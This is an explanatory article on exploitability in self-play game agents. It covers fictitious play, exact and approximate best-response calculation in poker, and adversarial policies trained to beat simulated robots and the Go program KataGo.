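# Exploitability of self-play agents by opponents trained to beat them

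## What exploitability is, and why self-play can leave it high

Exploitability is a game theory measure of how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Agents that learn a game by playing against themselves can beat champions and still be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues defeated the Go program KataGo in almost every game, using opponents that lose to human amateurs.

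A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually a neural network, sometimes combined with a search through possible continuations. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a win can count +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The best response to a fixed opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the first player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. An equilibrium policy guarantees the first player at least this value on average, and the second player at least its negative, against any opponent.

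Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a policy π as

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v - u(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where v is the value of the game for the player using π, b(π) is the best response to π, and u(π, b(π)) is what π earns on average when the two meet. In large games v is often unknown. But if the players swap seats after every game, any advantage of moving first cancels out, the value becomes zero, and exploitability is just the average winnings of the best response. (Some papers report the sum over the two seats, under the names NashConv or duality gap, and so print figures twice as large.)

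Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and its only equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. Suppose a policy instead plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games, loses 30% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Always playing rock breaks even against this policy, always playing scissors loses 0.1 per game, and no mixture of the three moves does better than paper alone. The policy's exploitability is the game's value minus the policy's payoff against its best opponent, or 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

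A policy with low exploitability does not necessarily win a lot. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) notes that equilibrium play is safe but forgoes gains against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy averages a score of 0 against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper would win every game against that opponent, but it would lose every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

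### Self-play and cycles

In self-play, an agent trains against its current self or its own past versions. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write the simplest version as a loop that repeatedly replaces the current policy with one that beats it. Self-play is attractive because the opponent always has about the right strength. A learner facing one fixed, weak opponent soon wins every game and gets almost no signal about how to improve.

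The loop makes the agent stronger overall only if beating the latest version also means beating the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a loop that starts from always-rock finds always-paper, then always-scissors, then always-rock again. Each policy beats its predecessor every time, so the agent appears to improve steadily. But exploitability stays at 1, the maximum, because at every step some move beats the current policy in every game.

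This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is called non-transitivity. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that games in which the same function scores every pair of agents split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings, so self-play works well. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. A tournament can't rule out cycles, because an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has built yet. For example, rock looks worse than paper to someone who has never seen scissors.

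### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, changes the loop so that each new policy is a best response to the average of all past policies rather than to the latest one. Suppose it starts from rock again and breaks ties by choosing the move it did not just play. The first ten moves are then rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. The second move is repeated because paper is still the best reply to an even mix of rock and paper. The average of the ten moves is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, which is the policy from the example above, with exploitability 0.1. After a hundred rounds, exploitability is 0.01.

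Only the average policy becomes less exploitable. The newest policy always plays just one of rock, paper or scissors, so it remains as exploitable as ever. The guarantee doesn't apply if a developer deploys the final policy instead of the average.

This guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adds potential games, in which a single function captures every player's incentive to change. It also draws on a result later than Robinson's that allows approximate best responses, as long as the error shrinks to zero over the rounds. The paper's method can therefore learn each response by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward, and train a second model to imitate the agent's own average behaviour.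 Outside these classes of games, the averages may never settle. The first counterexample, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), was a 1964 game by Lloyd Shapley with three moves per player.

Convergence can also be very slow. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that in rock-paper-scissors and larger games of the same kind, exploitability falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, up to a constant. This holds however the players break ties, provided both start the same way. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds in all zero-sum games, but it does not. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number k from 2 upward, a game in which exploitability after t rounds shrinks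 only like $t^{-1/k}$. The game for k = 4 has 20 moves per player, and halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. For k = 8 there are 76 moves and the factor is 256. These games were designed to be slow, and convergence may well be faster in Go, but a guarantee of eventual convergence is of limited use for a training run with a fixed budget.

### Three further sources of blind spots

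Many self-play systems already sample opponents from their own past, which is fairly close to fictitious play. The proofs still do not cover them, because a neural network trained for a finite time is not a best response, and its error is not guaranteed to approach zero.

Self-play can fall short by settling in a local equilibrium, where no small change to the policy would improve it but some large change would. For example, strength in a game might depend on a single number that training adjusts in small steps, with a low peak at 1 and a much higher one at 9. Self-play that starts near 1 climbs the low peak and stops there. The policy doesn't cycle and training looks finished, but a player at 9 beats it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that an opponent trained from a random starting point can avoid this local equilibrium, since it probably starts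 far from where the self-play agent settled. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect a similar problem in Go, because the weakness remained after they changed the type of neural network. They suggest that an agent has little reason to explore when its opponent is identical in strength and reasoning, but they reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly.

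Self-play can also leave exploitability high because it produces data only about the positions it reaches, and an opponent with other habits reaches different ones. Suppose a Go program has a blunder that loses the game but arises in only one self-play game in a million. Correcting it would change the result of one training game in a million, so training exerts almost no pressure to correct it. But an opponent who knows of the blunder can steer toward it in every game, because the opponent chooses half the moves. If the steering always works, the program loses every game to that opponent, and its exploitability is at its maximum. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already, so those that remain are hard to stumble on.

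Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, give the coverage problem an exact form, for a learner that has a fixed set of recorded games and cannot play more. Their example has two moves for each side. The row player wants a high number, the column player a low one, and the records leave out one combination:

| | Column plays b1 | Column plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
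| Row plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row plays a2 | no data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a1 against b1 if the missing number is 0, and a2 against b2 if it is 1. The learner can't find out which from more records of the other three cells, and whatever it chooses, the exploitabilities of its two strategies add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games. The general theorem is that the data must cover each equilibrium strategy against everything the other side might do, so records of two perfect players playing each other would not be enough. The theorem does not apply directly to a self-play agent, because the agent gathers its own data, but a run that has stopped visiting some region of the game is in much the same position as this learner.

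Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, too many for any amount of play to cover. For nearly all of them, the agent relies on its network to generalize from what it learned elsewhere, and networks can do this badly. Tseng and colleagues found that Go programs trained against one losing pattern still lost to variants that look only slightly different to a human player. Gleave and colleagues found that the internal activity of simulated robots' policy networks went far outside its usual range when the robots faced an opponent trained to beat them. The robots lost because the opponent's training had selected unfamiliar positions that would defeat them. Unfamiliarity alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unfamiliar but won less than 1% of the time in most of the games tested.

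### The spinning-top argument

There is a serious argument that cycles should stop mattering for very strong agents. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles counter each other, and narrow at the upper tip, where skill decides nearly everything.

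The middle is very wide. The proof relies on the fact that players can send messages through their moves. In Go, each player can fill half the board in an order that encodes about 1,000 bits while both a win and a loss remain possible. One can therefore write down $2^{1000}$ strategies that first encode their identity in their moves and then win or lose on purpose according to any table of results, including one that forms a single enormous cycle. These strategies are weak and nobody would play them, but they show that a learner moving among mediocre strategies could cycle forever.

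The evidence for the narrowing toward the tip is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, using for most of them about 1,000 agents built from standard search algorithms at different depths. They computed the equilibrium mixture of the whole population, set aside the agents in it as the top cluster, and repeated the step with the remaining agents. Clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank toward both ends. In Blotto, a game of dividing forces between battlefields that theorists study and few people play, clusters instead kept growing with skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same shape in records of human play in online chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. According to *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023),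 the results among 888 policies from the league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, also broadly fit, though there were significant cycles among the policies.

An agent therefore needs a varied population of training opponents while it is mediocre, and fewer as it improves. In a purely transitive game, playing against itself is enough. The argument also implies that any opponent that beats a superhuman agent should be very strong in its own right.

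KataGo's losses to opponents weaker than amateurs contradict that prediction as most people would read it, but the hypothesis itself may survive. In its strictest version, every strategy in a higher layer of the top beats every strategy in a lower one, so the members of a cycle must all share a layer. KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so all three belong in the same layer, somewhere in the wide part. On this reading, the tip may be as narrow as Czarnecki and colleagues say, but KataGo is not near it, and a rating earned against ordinary opponents no longer shows how high an agent stands. A sample of 1,000 search programs would not reveal the problem either, because it contains no opponent trained to beat a particular agent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that learning algorithms can end up with highly exploitable strategies, and that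 cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

### What a trained adversary proves

Computing an exact best response requires examining the whole game, which is infeasible for Go or chess, but an approximate one can be trained. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) do this in *Approximate Exploitability* by freezing one player's policy. That player then becomes part of the environment, and the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The frozen policy is the victim, and the policy trained to beat it is the adversary.

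An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In a game without draws, where the players alternate sides, an adversary that wins a share w of its games earns w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 on average. The best response earns at least as much, so the victim's exploitability is at least 2w − 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A win rate of 75% proves at least 0.5, and 97% proves at least 0.94. A win rate of 50% or less proves nothing, because the victim may be hard to exploit or the adversary may have had too little training, a poor starting point or bad luck.

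Even an exact exploitability figure would not measure how hard the exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs, a strong one with a single losing line and one that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a best response beats either one every time, but the first is obviously the better player. They suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit, which separates the two programs because an opponent needs no training to beat the one that always resigns.

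## Calculating exploitability in poker, and estimating it in larger games

Poker researchers could calculate exploitability exactly years before anyone trained an adversary against a Go program. They tested this on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can fold, call or raise in each of four betting rounds. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h, while a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mBB/h.

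### Walking the game tree

A computer can find a best response by walking the game tree, which has a branch for every deal of the cards and every action. It works backward from the ends of the game, where the rules fix the payoffs. Where chance or the victim acts, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Where the responding player acts, it keeps the branch with the highest value. The value at the root is what the best response wins on average.

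Hidden cards complicate the calculation, because the responder must choose the same action against every hand the victim might hold. Take a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, in which each player puts in one chip and the victim may bet one more. Suppose the victim always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack, and the responder holds the queen. The chance that the victim has the king and bets is 0.5, and the chance that it has the jack and bets is 0.25. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, which comes to 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Folding loses one chip in either case, which comes to −(0.25 + 0.5) = −0.75, so the best response is to call. If the victim bet with the jack less than a third of the time, folding would be better.

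Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in limit hold'em, and visiting each of them once would take ten years at three billion states per second. They instead walked a much smaller tree that contains only public information, meaning the bets and the shared cards. At any point in this tree, a player may hold up to 1,326 pairs of cards. The ordinary walk looks up the victim's policy again for each hand the responder might hold, although the victim can't see that hand or react to it. The public walk looks up the victim's probabilities once, carries them along as a list, and returns a list of values with one entry for each of the responder's hands. The answer is still exact, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

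The calculation can also be made faster at the end of each hand. Once all five shared cards are on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so comparing every pair takes over a million steps. Sorting the hands by strength and sweeping through them once gives the same totals, after a correction for hands that share a card. Merging deals that differ only by a swap of suits made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work was split into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors finished in just over a day.

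### What the first exact figures showed

No program of the time could solve the whole game. Most teams instead solved a smaller one that treats similar hands as if they were the same, a simplification known as card abstraction, and then played that solution in the real game. Johanson and colleagues calculated how exploitable seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition were, and compared this with their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program:

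| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mBB/h) | Exploitability (mBB/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Less exploitable programs did not always get better tournament results. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, but it narrowly beat or tied both. PULPO, one of the most exploitable of the seven, won the competition's other event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants. Its designers had accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent who did not know a program's full policy in advance could win close to the program's calculated exploitability.

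Finer card groupings lowered exploitability fairly steadily. Longer training on a given grouping lowered it less reliably. In the simplified game, exploitability kept falling, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. The policy was overfitting to the simplified game, which only the exact calculation showed.

### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that trained on the full game instead of a simplified one. Cepheus learned by a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. At every decision point, each player keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, of how much better that action would have done than the policy in use. The player then chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to it. If raising has a regret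 of 3, calling 1 and folding −2, the player raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. The version used for Cepheus, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked poor can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful.

The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and ended with an exploitability of 0.986 mBB/h. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" below about 1 mBB/h, a threshold they derive from a human lifetime of play. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so even a perfect adversary with an edge of roughly 1 mBB/h would have a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after that many hands.

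Self-play can therefore come very close to unexploitable. But CFR+ updated every decision point in the game on each of its 1,579 passes, and it stored separate numbers for each of about 10¹³ decision points. It left no regions of the game unvisited and didn't rely on a neural network to estimate unseen positions, which are two of the main suspected causes of exploitability in Go. Cepheus plays its final policy, although the usual guarantee for this kind of learning covers only the average policy. Bowling and colleagues could justify this because they measured the exploitability of both policies and found that the average was more exploitable.

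Playing against a nearly perfect player mostly does not reveal how exploitable a program is, because equilibrium play passes up gains against weak opponents. A best response wins 298 mBB/h from the 2007 version of Hyperborean, but Cepheus, the nearly perfect player, wins only 27. The 2009 version was far more exploitable than the 2008 one, at 441 mBB/h compared with 267, yet it lost slightly less to Cepheus.

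### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10¹⁶⁰ and makes the exact calculation infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a shortcut called local best response instead. The attacker needs to know the victim's policy, which is how likely the victim is to take each action with each hand.

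At the start of a hand, the attacker gives equal probability to every pair of cards the victim could hold. Each time the victim acts, the attacker updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the victim raises nine times as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of twos, one raise multiplies the probability of aces relative to twos by nine.

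On its own turn, the attacker looks one action ahead. It assumes that the victim may fold to a bet, but that otherwise both players will check and call until the end. If w is the attacker's chance of winning at that point, P the pot and c the amount it must add to stay in, calling is worth

$$wP - (1-w)c$$

To value a bet of size a, the attacker works out the probability f that the victim folds, and its chance w′ of beating the hands that do not fold. The bet is worth

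$$fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,]$$

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the attacker wins 40% of the time. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold 60% of the time, and the attacker beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5, so the attacker bluffs. The attacker always takes the most valuable action, and folds if no other action is worth more than zero.

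As with a trained adversary, the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling used the method against the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, the second- and third-placed programs of the 2016 competition, and a policy built without any card grouping. Its winnings, in mBB/h, varied greatly with the actions they allowed it:

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card grouping |
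|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The matches between the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mBB/h, but the two tested here each lose thousands of mBB/h to an attacker that looks one action ahead. All four competition programs would do far better against it by folding every hand, which would lose 750 mBB/h. The attacker wins more when it has to wait until the last two rounds to bet, because it is greedy. When it can bet earlier, it bets heavily as soon as it is ahead, before the later cards have shown whether it will stay ahead.

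Most of these losses come from card grouping. The programs' simplified games almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so in the second row of the table the programs represent the betting exactly and only the cards imprecisely. Allowing bets from outside the simplified game slightly increased the losses of the 2013 Hyperborean and did not increase those of the 2014 version. Lisý and Bowling note that recent programs have generally converged well within their simplified games. This failure therefore differs from cycling in self-play, because training roughly solved the simplified game, but that game differs from the full one.

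A failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, as the results for the policy without card grouping show. The policy beat the attacker by 424 mBB/h when the attacker could only fold or call, and by 536 when the attacker could also make pot-sized and all-in bets. But an exact best response limited to those same bets beats the policy by 90. The policy had trained with only those bet sizes and had to treat any other bet as one it knew. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won by 2,403 mBB/h.

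Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, cite these results as evidence of massive flaws in programs that rely on simplified games. Their own program, which beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, computes a new solution for the actual cards and bets each time it must act. It searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. They found DeepStack substantially harder to exploit than the card-grouping programs. They also proved an upper limit on the general method's exploitability, and this limit falls as the network's errors shrink and the computation grows. But to play at normal speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and they acknowledge that this voids the proof.

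### Learning the attack

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb about checking and calling that applies only to poker. The approximate best response of Timbers and colleagues replaces this rule with a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning against the frozen victim, that estimates how good each position is for the attacker. It also uses a tree search that looks many moves ahead instead of one. The search uses the victim's own policy to choose the victim's replies. In games with hidden cards, it samples the victim's hand using the exact probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

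In small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the method recovered at least 95% of it against rough approximations of equilibrium play. It did less well in no-limit hold'em, where it won 1,259 mBB/h from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response won less than that when it could bet in every round. When Lisý and Bowling restricted its betting to later rounds, it won 4,020 mBB/h, so a general method can miss most of what a poker-specific adjustment finds.

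In Go, the victims were two agents trained with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. They differed only in how they had learned to evaluate positions. The weaker agent won 23% of its games against the stronger one, but the attacker won only about 20% of games against the weaker agent, compared with 40% against the stronger. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent is less exploitable. The evidence is thin, because win rates below 50% prove nothing about how exploitable either agent is.

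The first figures proved far too low when Timbers and colleagues changed the attacker's training. They started it against a victim that searched very little, then raised the amount of search in stages, up to 800 simulated continuations (called visits) per move. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues report that in the same experiment the attacker won 90% of games against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 visits, so the victim's exploitability was at least 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. They estimate that with 800 visits the victim plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

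### Solly and the three-player problem

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a trained attacker to track an agent's progress during self-play. Their agent, Solly, plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players hold hidden digits and make rising claims about how often a digit occurs across all hands. When everyone else challenges a claim, the player who made it wins one unit from each opponent if it is true and pays each of them one unit if it is false. The attacker earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly from early in training and about 0.25 against later versions.

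These figures come from a three-player game, where the most an attacker can earn is 2 units per round. They are lower bounds, so part of the fall could mean that Solly's weaknesses became harder to find rather than smaller. Dewey and colleagues did try a larger attacker network, but it found nothing more.

Even an exact figure would be a weaker guarantee with three players than with two. The attacker faced two copies of Solly, so its reward measures how much one player gains by deviating while the other two keep their strategies fixed. A low value would also limit how much Solly can lose to any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in a three-player game, because two opponents may play in ways that happen to help each other. Dewey and colleagues saw signs of this when Solly played against two copies of o3, an OpenAI language model. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the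 other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suspect that each copy's predictable bids revealed its hand to the other.

Solly also plays a two-player version, where exploitability has its usual meaning. In that version, a trained attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands, gaining about 0.12 units per hand out of a possible 1.

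## Adversaries trained against frozen agents in simulated robotics and Go

Most of the attacks described so far relied on direct access to the victim's policy. An adversary can also learn with much less, by playing the victim many times and keeping whatever wins. Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated robots. Like Timbers and colleagues, they froze the victim's policy $\pi_v$ and trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. If T is the rule that gives the next state of the game from the current state s and both players' actions, the adversary faces the new rule

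$$T_\alpha(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

The adversary picks an action, the frozen policy picks the victim's action, and the game advances to its next state. The adversary receives a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries black-box access, so they could play the victim any number of times but observe only its actions. In Go, Wang and colleagues allowed gray-box access, which also lets the adversary run the victim's network on any position. Neither team gave its adversaries access to the victim's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has gray-box access to it, and developers often freeze a system before they release it.

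### Robots that lose to an opponent lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another team had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against random past versions of their opponents. They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker, which had trained alongside the runner, won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

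This gap proves that the original runner and blocker were not in equilibrium, because a new blocker scored much higher against the same runner. Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the blocker's average score rose from −0.06 to 0.72. The sum of the original pair's exploitabilities equals the total of what each could gain by changing alone, so it is at least 0.78. It is less certain how much of this is due to the runner, because the two roles differ and nobody knows the value of the game. If a perfect blocker could win 86% of games against any runner, the original runner would be faultless and the original blocker would be bad at blocking.

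That is hard to believe of a blocker that lies on the ground, and a test with a blinded runner makes it harder. Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, then repeated the games:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

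Blinding the runner to its opponent's position made it perform worse against the normal blocker but raised its win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. The adversary therefore won because seeing its body position led the runner's network to choose bad movements, not because it physically got in the runner's way.

Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless almost never won, so odd behaviour alone was rarely enough to beat the agents. The exception was the penalty shoot-out, where such goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often misses an undefended goal. Winning from the ground is therefore less impressive in the shoot-out than in You Shall Not Pass.

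The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to influence what the victim observes (15 numbers describe the four-legged body's position, compared with 24 for the humanoid). But a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

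### Training an adversary against KataGo

These robots were not superhuman, so they might have lost only because they were poor players. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 search visits per move.

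The Go adversary learned by nearly the same procedure as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It trained only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about one forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position.

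The adversary's tree search predicts KataGo's replies by sampling moves from KataGo's own network, much as Timbers and colleagues used the victim's policy in their search. At the adversary's turns, in a position x, it follows the usual rule and explores the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result after the move, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives it, S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions already examined from x and from c onward, and α is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search spends more time on a move, so the search also tries moves it has examined less. This method treats KataGo as playing without search. Running KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns would be more accurate, but it would multiply the amount of computation by KataGo's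 number of visits.

A randomly initialized network loses every game to a strong program and would learn little from it. The adversary therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, first 50% and later 75%. In the longer of the two main training runs, it played 11 versions without search, then played the last of them again as that version's search was increased, up to 131,072 visits per move.

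### The passing attack

The first adversary's training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It takes one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaves a few weak stones scattered inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them, but it passes instead, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules in use, KataGo gets no points for empty space in areas that still contain enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its final move that it would win by 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86.

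Many Go players did not accept this as a win. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, critics pointed out that two humans would agree that the scattered stones were dead and award KataGo the game. Some also argued that KataGo had trained under different rules. One of the researchers replied that KataGo trains under many rule sets, that its network takes the current rules as input, and that it would lose these games under every rule set of this type it has ever supported. One critic checked the definitions and withdrew the claim that the rules differed. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass earlier for the convenience of human opponents.

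The attack meets the definition of exploitability, which depends only on the rules in force, but it has little practical importance because a little search stops it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. David Wu, KataGo's creator, could not reproduce the losing passes when KataGo used even a tiny amount of search. When the researchers repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits and 8% with 16.

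Another objection in the LessWrong discussion was that textbooks already explain that self-play can leave an agent exploitable. The researchers replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

Wang and colleagues then blocked the exploit with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory it is certain to keep. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, the patch was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same exploit. The researchers next trained another adversary from random weights against the patched KataGo.

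### The cyclic attack

The new adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds this group with a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. Once it has filled the last empty points next to the ring, it captures the whole ring at once, and KataGo cannot recover.

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows a typical game with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that Pelrine thinks even someone with a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and it often drops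 sharply only one move before the capture.

Wu suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information along its connected stones. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network may count the same empty points several times. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the ring shape itself causes the errors, but not that double counting is the reason.

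The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, unpatched | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million, unpatched | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million, unpatched | 72% | 50 |

The high win rates against the unpatched program rule out the patch as the cause. The last two rows are based on few games, and the final row is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

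Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Each game took a lot of computation because KataGo was searching so much by the end of the adversary's training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

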